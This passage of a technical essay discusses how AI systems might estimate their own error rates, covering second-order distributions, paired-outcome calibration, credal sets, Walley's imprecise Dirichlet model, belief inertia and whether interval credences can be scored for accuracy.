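A system can easily build a second-order distribution for one class of questions by starting from a prior, such as Beta(1,1), and counting errors. It is harder to train a model to produce a suitable distribution for every new input, the way a classifier produces a probability.

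Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, describe a model that reads X-rays and gives many scans a 50% probability of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every one of these scans may be ambiguous, so that a doctor would be equally likely to say yes or no. Or half may be clear cases for a cast and half clear cases against, but the model can't tell which are which. If each scan comes with one doctor's verdict, half the verdicts are yes in both situations, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

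Several research groups nevertheless tried to train models to output second-order distributions from single outcomes, including in evidential deep learning. A common approach was to average an ordinary loss over the distribution. With squared error and an outcome y of 0 or 1, that average is

∫ (r − y)² f(r) dr = (m − y)² + σ².

Any spread in the distribution adds to the loss, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on a single rate. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, prove that this happens at any sample size, so a model trained on ten coin tosses will produce a distribution as narrow as that of a model trained on a million.

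Developers had tried to prevent this by adding a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution, but the spread then depends on the penalty's weight. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (a uniform distribution). After ten tosses, the learner's uncertainty was 0 with a weight of 0.00001, 7.4 with a weight of 0.1 and 9.96 with a weight of 10. With the largest weight, it was still 4.9 after 100,000 tosses. Results were similar for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time.

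A cleverer loss wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster's distribution has mean m, and a scoring rule gives a report g the loss L(g, y). The forecaster expects a loss of

(1 − m) L(g, 0) + m L(g, 1),

which depends on its distribution only through the mean. A forecaster with Beta(1,1) and one with Beta(50,50) therefore expect the same loss from every possible report, and no rule can make each of them prefer the truth. A rule can avoid punishing honesty by grading only the mean, but it can't reward honesty about the spread. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, conclude that learning at this level has to be Bayesian. It needs a prior, and the prior affects how uncertain the model will be.

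### Learning from pairs of outcomes

Two independent verdicts per scan would show whether the scans in the X-ray case are ambiguous. If they all are, two doctors will both say yes on a quarter of them and disagree on half. If the scans are all unambiguous, the doctors will both say yes on half and never disagree. The share of scans with two yeses is m² + σ², the same quantity as the probability of two errors in the Beta example, so subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance.

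Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. Their model predicts two independent answers to each question and sees the first before predicting the second. A model that already knows how often experts give each answer gains nothing from looking, so any change in its prediction shows what it doesn't know. If p(y) is its first probability for answer y, and p(y | y) is its probability for y after seeing that someone else gave y, the variance is

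σ² = p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y)).

The variance is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for the ambiguous scans and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the clear ones. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model whose predictions of pairs are calibrated also has the right mean and variance, averaged over the inputs it can't tell apart. For such a model, the true rate lies within √(σ²/0.05) of the mean for at least 95% of inputs with a reported variance σ². With the variance of Beta(50,50), that distance is 0.22. The interval is wide because it has to hold for every distribution with that variance.

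The researchers tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The models had to predict the share of people who would choose each label. An ensemble of eight networks, with the disagreement between its members used as the variance, predicted a squared error of 0.014, but the actual error was 0.053. When the researchers scrambled part of each image and added extra classes, the actual error rose to 0.148, while the ensemble's prediction stayed at 0.014. The better of two models trained on pairs predicted 0.054 on the original images, where the actual error was 0.052, and 0.153 on the altered task, where it was 0.150.

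The method also worked on a small language model trained to make statements about the digits of π. It divides the probability the model gives a statement by the probability the model gives the same statement after seeing it as someone else's answer. For a calibrated model, the chance that a statement is false is at most one minus this ratio, and the bound mostly held. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases it reached about 10,000.

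Ahdritz and colleagues extended the idea from pairs to any number of outcomes. They call a model higher-order calibrated if, among all the inputs for which it predicts a given distribution of rates, the true rates have that distribution. With k outcomes per input, a model can learn the first k moments of the distribution, which are the averages of the rate r, r² and so on up to rᵏ. Two outcomes give the mean and variance, and more outcomes give more detail about the shape, though the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k.

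More recently, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, used pairs of outcomes to fit a correction to both the mean and the variance reported by an existing model. In a simulation with a poorly trained ensemble, the correction raised the correlation between the reported and true variance from 0.10 to 0.74.

The researchers also simulated a clinic that can refer patients to a panel of specialists for a small penalty. A referral loses 0.06 units of benefit on average for patients whose true risk is 50%, but gains about 0.23 for an even mix of patients with risks of 12% and 88%. The mean risk is 50% in both groups, so the clinic referred almost nobody when only the mean was corrected. Another test used crowd workers' judgements of sentiment about the weather to predict which items two new workers would disagree on. The full correction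 found 46.4 disagreements per 100 items, compared with 30.9 for a correction to the mean alone and 49.8 for perfect knowledge. Everyday gains may be smaller, because the researchers had arranged the items so that the mean wouldn't help.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a test that needs only one outcome per input. A model passes if, for every distribution it reports, the outcome occurs as often as the mean implies. The test would catch a model whose mean of 50% is accurate when the spread is narrow but too high when the spread is wide. But a calibrated model that attached wide and narrow spreads at random would also pass, so the test can't show that the spreads are right. Hoarau proves that if a model passes, knowing the spread as well as the mean doesn't help predict the next outcome, which agrees with the averaging argument.

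Getting a second outcome for a model's own errors requires a second attempt at the question. A model with a 50% success rate might always get the same half of the questions right, or it might have a 50% chance of success on each question. Marking two attempts per question distinguishes these cases, since both attempts fail on 50% of questions in the first case and on 25% in the second. Marking the same factual answer twice adds no information, because its error rate is either 0 or 1 and the variance is therefore always m(1 − m), where m is the mean. Ahdritz and colleagues give a patient's health as an example of an outcome that happens only once, and regard this limit as inherent in the problem.

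### What repeated sampling can and can't supply

Repeatedly sampling a language model's answers takes little compute and can reveal uncertainty that token probabilities don't show. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model answered D to a multiple-choice question with near-certain token probabilities, but five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C.

Unlike the paired outcomes, these samples come from the model itself, so they can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the model was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all samples agreed. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that commonly mislead people, the spread of meanings across five samples was greater for a wrong answer than for a right one only 58% of the time. Predictors that used the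 model's activations distinguished the wrong answer from the right one 77% to 92% of the time.

Independent samples also can't distinguish the two Beta distributions, because a model with either one would say "wrong" half the time if it answered according to its credence. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to vary more than the random choice of tokens. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) rewords the question and treats changes across wordings as a sign of missing knowledge and changes within one wording as sampling noise. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a measure from Yadkori and colleagues (2024), who had a model answer repeatedly in sequence and measured how much its answers depended on one another. This resembles the method of Johnson and colleagues, except that the model sees its own earlier answers instead of an expert's. But a model might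 repeat itself to stay consistent, and a firmly held false belief would look the same as knowledge.

### Doubt about which distribution is right

The averaging argument requires someone to choose a second-order distribution to start from. Suppose a system has answered 300 test questions without an error. With a Beta(1,1) prior, its probability of error on the next question is 1/302, or about 3,300 errors in a million uses. A more optimistic developer might choose a Beta(0.01,1) prior, which puts 87% of its probability on error rates below one in a million. With that prior, the same test results give about 33 errors in a million uses.

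A defender of precision can also average over the two priors. Equal starting weights give an estimate of about 45 errors in a million, and weights of 99 to 1 in favour of Beta(1,1) give about 880. Someone who is unsure of the weights can put a distribution over them too, but the same question then arises about that distribution. Carr accepts that a reasoner can be uncertain about its second-order credences, and so on without end, but she doesn't see this as a reason to give up precision, since the reasoner can act on its first-order credence at any point.

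If the system answered 30,000 questions without an error, the two priors' estimates would still differ by a factor of 100. A single error on question 301 would reduce the factor to about two.

Until an error occurs, the estimate of 45 mostly reflects the choice of priors and weights, but a user who sees only that number can't know this. If the system also reported the estimate's resilience, the user would learn that one error could change it greatly, but not that different weights would have given 880 on the same evidence. Critics of precision think a system with no grounds for choosing the weights should report the whole range, from 33 to 3,300.

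## Sets of probabilities in place of a single one

Philosophers usually argue for a range of probabilities using the example of a coin. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, adapts the example from the philosopher James Joyce. Someone knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. How confident should they be that the next toss will land heads?

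A defender of single numbers would average the possible chances, which gives 0.5 if they are all equally likely. Joyce thinks 0.5 is irrational for the mystery coin, because a person who adopts it acts as if they had a reason to rule out the other chances. He thinks the person's state of belief should include every probability from 0.05 to 0.95.

That argument is weak as it stands. Rinard (2013) points out in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that ruling out a chance of 0.9 would mean giving no credence to the claim that the chance is 0.9. Someone who averages over the possible chances doesn't do that. Joyce also accepts that an unknown chance doesn't always call for a range of probabilities. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether a ball comes from an urn of blue balls or an urn of red ones. After the toss, the chance of drawing blue is either 0 or 1, but Joyce would still be exactly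 50% confident of blue.

In the urn example, the toss gives a reason to weight the two possible chances equally. There is no comparable reason for any particular weighting of the mystery coin's possible chances, and this is a better argument for a range.

### Why a single prior looks arbitrary

Treating every possibility as equally likely gives different probabilities depending on how the possibilities are described. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) discusses Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 metres. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that a box has sides of 1 metre or less is one half. But the faces of these boxes have areas of up to 4 square metres, and if all areas are equally likely, the same probability is only one quarter.

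Error rates have the same problem. Suppose a developer knows only that a system gets between 1% and 10% of answers wrong. If all rates in that range are equally likely, the probability that the next answer is wrong is 5.5%. The developer could also describe the same range as 10 to 100 answers per error. If all those numbers are equally likely, the probability is about 2.6%.

Some defenders of single numbers would use whichever description the evidence came in. Others let each person choose, so two developers with the same evidence could reasonably say 5.5% and 2.6%. Isaac Levi, whom Elga quotes in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, thought a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on some evidence.

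### Lower and upper probabilities

The alternative is to keep all the candidates. A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent one state of belief. The lower probability of an event A is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest:

L(A) = min p(A) and U(A) = max p(A), so that U(A) = 1 − L(not A).

If there is no smallest or largest value, the limit takes its place. For the mystery coin, heads and tails each have a lower probability of 0.05 and an upper probability of 0.95.

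The set contains more information than these two numbers. Every member that gives heads a probability of 0.3 also gives tails 0.7, and every member makes heads on the first toss at least as likely as heads on both of the first two tosses. A person with this credal set can therefore be sure that one event is at least as likely as another without having a definite probability for either.

The statistician Peter Walley interpreted the two numbers as prices for a bet, such as a ticket that pays £1 if the coin lands heads. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for. With the mystery coin, they would buy at up to 5p, sell at 95p or more, and do neither at prices in between. For someone with a precise credence, the two prices are the same.

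Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone whose betting prices break the laws of probability can be made to lose money for certain. His argument requires people to take one side or the other of every bet, a requirement Walley dropped. According to a theorem Bradley cites, a person's buying prices avoid certain losses, and commit them to every combination of bets that is certain to win, if and only if the prices are the lower probabilities of some credal set. So a gap between buying and selling prices isn't incoherent in this sense, although Elga argues that someone with such a gap could turn down a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit.

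The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Jon Williamson. Someone might refuse all but very favourable bets out of caution, in which case the gap between their buying and selling prices is little evidence of what they believe. Asking for a single price avoids this problem. The entry weighs this against Mark Kaplan's 1983 point that a person who says 0.8 because they have to say something may have no reason for 0.8.

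### An interval or an unsettled number

In *Reliabilism and Imprecise Credences*, Tang discusses a case from Scott Sturgeon in which someone knows only that between 80% and 90% of the balls in a box are red. Sturgeon thinks they should be "exactly 80% to 90% sure" of drawing a red one. On one reading, this is a definite attitude that consists of an interval, just as a precise credence consists of a single number. Ben Levinstein offers another reading, on which the person's precise credence is indeterminate. No fact about them settles whether it is 0.83 or 0.87, for example.

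Levi warned against confusing either of these with a third case, in which a person has a precise credence but can't tell exactly what it is. A language model could be in that position. In the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence moved by several points when someone reworded the request, and the movement might be noise around a single credence that the model can't report exactly.

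Choices could help show whether someone has a single hidden credence or a range of credences. Suppose a person can have either the £1 ticket on the mystery coin or a similar ticket on a fair coin, and has no preference. If they are 50% confident of heads in both cases, adding a penny to the fair coin's ticket should make them prefer it. If their credence in heads on the mystery coin runs from 0.05 to 0.95, they may still have no preference after the penny is added. The same test on a language model would need many repetitions, because random variation in its choices could hide a change in preference.

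This test doesn't distinguish an attitude that is itself an interval from a single probability that is unsettled. The difference matters mainly for grading, since Levinstein thinks imprecise credences are hard to score for accuracy only in the first case.

### How a set learns

To learn from evidence, a reasoner with a credal set updates each member separately by the usual rule. Rinard gives the example of an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly a tenth are. A member that starts with probability p for "all green" moves to

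p / (p + 0.1 × (1 − p))

after someone draws a green marble. If the members start between 0.1 and 0.9, one green marble moves the range to between 0.53 and 0.99. After three, with each marble going back into the urn before the next draw, every member is above 0.99. (Intervals don't always narrow. In some cases they widen whatever the evidence turns out to be, which is called dilation.)

For error rates, the standard method is the imprecise Dirichlet model, which Walley introduced in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996). Its members are prior distributions, and with only two outcomes, right and wrong, they are Beta distributions. Each member behaves as if it had already seen s answers, a share t of them wrong. After N graded answers with a errors, its probability that the next answer is wrong is

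(a + st) / (N + s).

The model fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. The lower and upper probabilities are therefore

L = a / (N + s) and U = (a + s) / (N + s).

The table shows the results for s = 2, along with the single number from the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), which is the member with t = 0.5.

| Graded answers | Errors | Lower | Upper | Uniform prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
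| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

After 20 answers the range is already fairly narrow. After 300 answers without an error, it runs from 0 to about 6,600 errors in a million uses. This range includes the estimates that the optimistic and uniform priors gave for the same record. One error on the next question would change the range to between 3,300 and 9,900.

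The model also solves a version of the box factory problem. If the developer divides errors into three kinds, there are four possible outcomes instead of two. After 3 errors in 20, a prior that treats the four outcomes alike gives a probability of error of (3 + 3)/(20 + 4) = 0.25, compared with 0.18 before the division. Walley's interval is 0.14 to 0.23 in both cases, because the formulas for its two ends don't contain the number of categories.

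After 30 errors in 200, Walley's interval of 0.15 to 0.16 shows only how much the probability of the next error depends on t. It is not a range of plausible error rates. A 95% confidence interval for the rate is far wider, from about 0.11 to 0.21. Walley's interval is narrower because each distribution in the set averages over its own uncertainty about the rate.

### When a set can't learn

If Rinard's reasoner starts with a set containing every probability from 0 to 1 for "all green", the set still spans 0 to 1 after four billion green marbles in a row. Each green marble multiplies the odds of "all green" by ten, but for any number of draws, the set includes starting odds so low that the updated odds are still low. This problem, called belief inertia, remains even if the set leaves out the endpoints 0 and 1.

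The same problem affects the mystery coin if the credal set includes every distribution over chances between 0.05 and 0.95. Some members put all their probability on a single chance, such as 0.9, and no number of tosses will change them. Someone could therefore see 500 heads in 1,000 tosses and still have a range of 0.05 to 0.95 for the probability of heads on the next toss.

Vallinder proves in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that excluding extreme priors doesn't ensure that evidence will narrow the range of probabilities. Suppose the set consists of all priors that give every band of possible error rates some probability and start with a probability of error between 0.05 and 0.95. Some of these priors barely change in response to evidence. A Beta prior with t = 0.9 and s = 1,000,000 still gives a probability of about 0.90 after 30 errors in 200. For any test record, some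 priors change little enough to end at any given value between 0.05 and 0.95, so the range never gets narrower than it was at the start.

Someone who defends single probabilities can also have a prior that changes slowly in response to evidence, but enough evidence will eventually change it. A permissive theory of single probabilities allows such a prior without requiring it, whereas Joyce's view requires people to include in their set every prior that their evidence doesn't rule out.

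Joyce accepts this result for the mystery coin. He argues that people who know nothing about a coin's bias also don't know how their opinions should change as they see how it lands. This is more plausible than it sounds, because a system that has no idea whether its mistakes in chemistry are related to its mistakes in law can't use one to estimate the other. But Vallinder argues that inertia would spread to nearly everything. A person who rules out only the priors that the evidence rules out must start with almost every prior. They would then stay maximally imprecise about almost any claim that their evidence doesn't logically settle, including ordinary scientific ones. Vallinder considers this a decisive reason to reject Joyce's view, and it would make the view useless for estimating errors.

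### Comparing confidence

Rinard has a second argument against ranges from 0 to 1, which uses two urns. One contains only green marbles, and the contents of the other are unknown. A reasonable person is more confident of drawing green from the first. On the usual interpretation, this means that every member of their credal set gives green a higher probability for the first urn than for the second, so no member can give green probability 1 for the second.

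The range also cannot include every number below 1. A third urn holds a million marbles, all green except one. A reasonable person is more confident of drawing green from this urn than from the unknown one, so every probability in the set for drawing green from the unknown urn must be below 0.999999.

This objection applies to Walley's model before any tests, when its interval runs from 0 to 1. A system with that interval for its first answer on a new task couldn't be more confident of an answer in simple addition than of that first answer, even if it had got 999,999 out of a million such additions right. The objection doesn't apply to the mystery coin, because its range stops at 0.95. A supporter of ranges can therefore accept Rinard's argument and still use narrower ranges, but then has to say where they end.

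### Fixing s, and what remains arbitrary

Bradley's solution to inertia is to limit how stubborn a prior can be, which fixing s does. With s = 2, the range can start at 0 to 1 and still narrow towards the true rate. Bradley points out that stubborn priors cause inertia, so there is no need to exclude priors with extreme values of t.

But someone has to choose s, and the choice affects the width of the interval. In Walley's own example, six marbles are drawn from a bag and one is red. R-universe, a site for statistical software, gives the probability that the next marble is red as 0.125 to 0.375 with s = 2 and 0.143 to 0.286 with s = 1. For a system with 3 errors in 20, raising s from 2 to 20 would widen the interval from 0.14–0.23 to 0.08–0.58.

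Vallinder thinks this puts supporters of ranges in a difficult position, because they reject single priors for going beyond the evidence, but excluding stubborn priors goes beyond it too. Bradley replies that s reflects a person's attitude to epistemic risk, meaning how quickly they are willing to draw conclusions, and that there needn't be one correct value. A defender of single numbers can say much the same about t. Vallinder suggests that supporters of ranges could instead make the weaker claim that single priors go far beyond the evidence when more modest steps are available.

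The weaker claim seems right to me only as a matter of degree, and the model shows the degree.

Walley's model requires a choice of s but not of t, and the choice matters less as the number of tests grows. With 30 errors in 200 tests, even s = 20 gives a range of 0.14 to 0.23.

Mistakes in grading are a more serious problem. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, prove that if a grader has any chance of marking right answers wrong and wrong answers right, Walley's interval stays at 0 to 1 however many answers the grader marks. Some members of the set initially make it almost certain that every answer is wrong, and under them each "right" counts as a grading mistake. Both human graders and language models that grade other models make such mistakes.

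In practice, a very small part of the set makes the interval too wide to be useful. In an example with 35 observations, each with a 20% chance of being misread, probabilities close to 1 came only from members with t within about 0.00001 of 1. Excluding those members would give a useful interval but would mean choosing a limit for t as well as for s.

### Sharp endpoints

Carr objected that evidence too vague to support one number is also too vague to support the two endpoints of a range. Rinard compares the problem to colour. Just as there is no first shade at which red becomes borderline red, there is no lowest number that might be someone's credence in drawing green from the unknown urn. Giving the members of the set different degrees of membership doesn't remove the problem, because there would still have to be a lowest number with a degree above zero.

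Her solution is to interpret a range such as 0.00001 to 0.99999 as meaning only that the person's credence is definitely not outside it, leaving open which numbers inside it are candidates. A slightly narrower range could then be equally accurate and more informative. No range would be the one correct description, so no endpoint would have to be exact. This would suit a system that reports its error rate as "between 10% and 30%", since few users would take those endpoints as exact.

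The encyclopedia entry replies more practically that models of belief are simplifications, and that a good one includes only as much detail as its purpose requires, just as a model of the tides must include the moon but can leave out Venus. Williamson would use a single number, but his argument assumes that a degree of belief is a betting price. If the entry is right, a program that compares an error rate with a threshold may need less detail than an engineer deciding whether to run more tests.

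The objection has no force when the evidence itself supplies the endpoints, as it does for the mystery coin and Sturgeon's box. Suppose a system carries out a task in two steps and gets each step right 90% of the time, but nobody knows whether the failures tend to occur together. The laws of probability then give

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both right) ≤ min(p, q),

where p and q are the success rates of the steps. The probability that both steps are right is between 80% and 90%. It is 81% if the failures are independent, but the two success rates don't show that they are.

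### Which self-estimates resemble the mystery coin

The closest match is a system whose error rate has known limits, with no information about where the rate falls between them. For example, the model that got 90% of history questions and 50% of law questions right might serve a new customer who will ask about both subjects in unknown proportions. If these rates carry over, its overall success rate will be between 50% and 90%. Once a question arrives and the model can recognize it as a law question, it can use the 50% rate instead of this range.

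A random mixture of models in known proportions has a single probability of error. If a company sends each request to one of two models with equal probability, and their error rates are 10% and 30%, the probability of an error is 20%. If a user knows only that one of the two models is answering, and not how the company chose it, the case for a range of 10% to 30% is much stronger.

A novel task is usually harder to handle than the mystery coin, because the chance of error may have no known limits. Similar tasks can suggest limits, but someone has to judge which tasks are similar. A few graded attempts at the new task would help more. Under Walley's model with s = 2, the first 20 attempts reduce the width of the probability interval from 1 to 0.09, whatever the results.

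A narrow interval can understate the uncertainty about an untested deployment. A system with 30 errors in 200 test answers gets an interval of 15% to 16% for its error rate, but only on the assumption that new questions come from the same source as the test questions. If they don't, the interval is as misleading as a single number. Suppose a system has an error rate of 10% on one large test and 30% on another, and nobody knows which test is closer to the deployment. A range of 10% to 30% would be reasonable if one of the tests matches the deployment, even though there is plenty of evidence, so the width of an interval doesn't measure how much evidence a system has.

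Single answers to factual questions are least like the coin, because once the model has said when the Victorian engineer was born, the chance that it is wrong is either 0 or 1. Vallinder notes that a rule requiring people to include every chance their evidence leaves open could make them maximally imprecise about past events. The same rule could give a model's answer a range of 0 to 1 even if the model gets that type of question right 999 times in 1,000. A useful range for a single answer has to come from the error rates of similar answers, so it depends on the choice of reference class, as a single probability does.

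## Whether an interval can be scored for accuracy

If some self-estimates ought to be ranges, developers need a way to train systems to report them. A model learns to report honestly only if training gives honest reports the best score. Scoring rules that do this for single probabilities have existed for decades, but several proofs show that no ordinary score can do it for intervals.

The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that reporting one's actual credence is the only way to get the best expected score. It uses the same squared error that Li and colleagues used to train models to state their confidence. The plain distance between report and result isn't proper. Under that rule, if a model has a credence of 0.8 that its answer is right, the model's expected penalty is 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and 0.20 for claiming certainty.

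Small additions can make a proper score improper. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) examines a Brier score with an extra penalty for forecasters whose favourite option turns out wrong. If all tied options count as favourites, a forecaster who gives every option the same probability never incurs the penalty, because the right option is always among them. Someone with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 then gets a better expected score by reporting a third for each option once the penalty exceeds about 0.093. A tie-breaking rule that always picks one favourite removes this defect.

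Some features of a belief have no strictly proper score. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a proof that this is true of the mode, the value a forecaster considers most probable.

### The impossibility theorem

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that intervals have no strictly proper score that is a real number and varies continuously. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, generalise the result slightly and present it as a conflict between six conditions:

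- A belief about a claim can be a set of numbers between 0 and 1, including any interval.
- The inaccuracy of a belief is a single number, zero or higher.
- Inaccuracy depends only on the belief and on whether the claim is true.
- Similar intervals have similar inaccuracy.
- If one belief is at least as accurate as another whatever the truth, anyone who counts the second as rational must also count the first as rational.
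- A rational reasoner counts only its own belief as rational.

"Rational" here means rational as far as accuracy is concerned. The last condition does the work of strict propriety.

The conditions conflict because the two ends of an interval can move independently. Moving one end at a time, an interval can change gradually from [0.2, 0.6] to [0.3, 0.6], then to [0.3, 0.7], then to [0.2, 0.7], and back to [0.2, 0.6]. Its inaccuracy if the claim is true changes continuously and returns to its starting value, so two different intervals along the way must have the same inaccuracy in that case. If the claim is false, one of those two is at least as accurate as the other. That interval is therefore at least as accurate whether the claim is true or false, so someone who holds the other interval has to count it as rational too, which the last condition forbids. Single numbers avoid this because they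 lie on a line, so a probability that changes continuously can return to its starting value only by passing back through the same numbers.

The loop can be arbitrarily small, so giving up continuity helps only if the score jumps almost everywhere. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler see no principled reason for such jumps. Allowing infinite inaccuracy for some beliefs, such as [0, 1], doesn't help either.

They would weaken the last condition, so that a rational reasoner counts its own belief as rational but may count others as rational too. This makes it possible to score intervals, but they prove that, given some further plausible conditions, every interval must get the same score as some single number within it. One such method scores an interval by its midpoint, which gives [0, 1] the same score as 0.5. As they acknowledge, this is useless to an experimenter who wants to know which of the two a person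 believes. It is also useless for training, because a model would gain nothing by reporting one instead of the other.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler don't think this counts against intervals, because the case for intervals was about the quality of evidence. In their example, Alison is a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops. Bill believes it only because he thinks every 19th-century president wore them. Their beliefs about Arthur are equally accurate, but Alison has better evidence for hers.

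### Schoenfield's proof for one coin

Schoenfield reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that a rational reasoner must prefer its own belief. She measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. She assumes that small changes in a single credence make small changes in its accuracy, and that certainty scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. She also assumes that no belief made up of coherent probabilities is dominated, meaning that no other belief is at least as accurate in every case and more accurate in some.

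Suppose the interval from 0.05 to 0.95 for heads on the mystery coin has accuracy r if the coin lands heads. As a single credence in heads rises from 0 to 1, its accuracy if the coin lands heads also goes from 0 to 1 without jumps, so some credence p must have accuracy r.

Since p and the interval are equally accurate on heads, if one were more accurate on tails, it would dominate the other. The assumptions rule out dominance in either direction, so the two are equally accurate on tails too.

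For example, if the accuracy of a single credence is one minus its squared error, a credence of 0.6 in heads scores 0.84 on heads and 0.64 on tails. An interval that also scores 0.84 on heads has to score 0.64 on tails. An interval centred on 0.5 should presumably score the same on heads and tails, so it has to score 0.75 on both, as a credence of 0.5 does.

Schoenfield adds the principle that nobody can be required to hold a belief if another belief is never less accurate. It follows that an interest in accuracy can't require an interval for the mystery coin. The proof doesn't show that the interval is less accurate than the number, or rule out other reasons for requiring the interval.

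She also sees a problem with permitting the interval. If the interval is never less accurate than 0.5, then by the same principle nobody is required to have a credence of 0.5, even if they know the coin is fair, which contradicts the Principal Principle. Defenders of single credences can avoid this problem by rejecting the assumption that intervals are never dominated, which they had no reason to accept.

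If the score otherwise depends only on the matching number, a developer could break the tie with a small bonus for wide or narrow reports, but the bonus would then determine the width, whatever the evidence. The model could choose the matching number and then pick whichever width earns the largest bonus.

### Scores that are not single numbers

According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, James Joyce replies that an imprecise belief has an imprecise accuracy. If a claim is true, the interval from 1/3 to 2/3 would get the whole range of squared errors from about 0.11 to 0.44.

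Schoenfield's second proof covers scores of any kind, provided that accuracy depends only on the credences and on which claims are true. An interval centred on 0.5 for heads is also centred on 0.5 for tails, so it is equally accurate however the coin lands, as is a credence of 0.5. If the interval were more accurate than the credence when the coin lands heads, it would also be more accurate when the coin lands tails, and so would dominate the credence.

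When accuracy scores are ranges, it is possible that neither of two beliefs is more accurate and that they aren't equally accurate either. Berger and Das reply in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision* that accuracy then gives no reason to choose the interval. Ranges also pose a more practical problem for training, because the usual methods need a single number to improve. Once a developer condenses the range into a single number, the impossibility theorem applies again.

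Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proposed a score that consists of two numbers in order of priority. For a report with lower end x and upper end y, the penalties are

(1 − x)² and 1 + (1 − y)² if the claim is true,

1 + x² and y² if it is false.

The second penalty matters only when two reports tie on the first. Suppose a cautious forecaster's credal set runs from a to b, and the forecaster judges each reported interval, from x to y, by its worst expected penalty under any probability p in the set. The first expected penalty is 1 + x² − 2px, which is largest at p = a, so the best choice is x = a. The second is y² + 2p(1 − y), which is largest at p = b, so the best choice is y = b. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting both ends honestly.

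Adding the two penalties would remove the incentive to report honestly. With a set from 0.2 to 0.8, the worst expected total penalty would be 1.68 for an honest report, but only 1.5 for reporting 0.5 as both ends.

Even with two penalties, the method assumes a forecaster that already has an interval and prepares for the worst case. Training on graded answers instead averages the penalties over observed outcomes. If a model is right on a share η of the questions it can't tell apart, the average penalties are lowest when x and y both equal η, so training would shrink the interval to a point. The same thing happened when researchers tried to train second-order distributions on single outcomes.

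Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, avoid scoring intervals altogether. They apply an ordinary strictly proper score to single forecasts and ask which forecasts a person with a credal set would consider acceptable. The answer depends on how that person makes decisions:

| A forecast is acceptable if | Forecasts the method recovers |
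| --- | --- |
| It is best according to some member of the set | Exactly the set, including any gaps |
| No other forecast is better according to every member | The set with its gaps filled in |
| Its worst expected score is the best available | One number |

Gaps between the possible probabilities can matter, and an interval can't show them. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler describe a coin from a factory that makes only two kinds, one landing heads a quarter of the time and the other three quarters. The interval from 0.25 to 0.75 would also include biases that the factory never produces.

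With the Brier score, the number in the last row is 0.5 if the range includes 0.5, and otherwise the end of the range nearest to it. Cautious models with ranges of 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 would therefore both report 0.5. The other two methods require the model to list every forecast it finds acceptable, but the score on any one forecast gives it no incentive to make that list complete.

### Konek's scores and attitudes to risk

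Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, urges researchers who use imprecise probabilities to justify them by their accuracy, as others have done for single credences. In an earlier proposal, Konek defined the inaccuracy of a set as

α × (inaccuracy of its most accurate member) + (1 − α) × (inaccuracy of its least accurate member).

The weight α represents an attitude to risk. It is above one half for someone who cares more about avoiding error than about getting close to the truth.

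Berger and Das use this formula with the Brier score to compare some beliefs about a coin. The table extends their calculation. Every belief in it is centred on 0.5, so its inaccuracy is the same whether the coin lands heads or tails.

| Belief about heads | α = 0.6 | α = 0.75 | α = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
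| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

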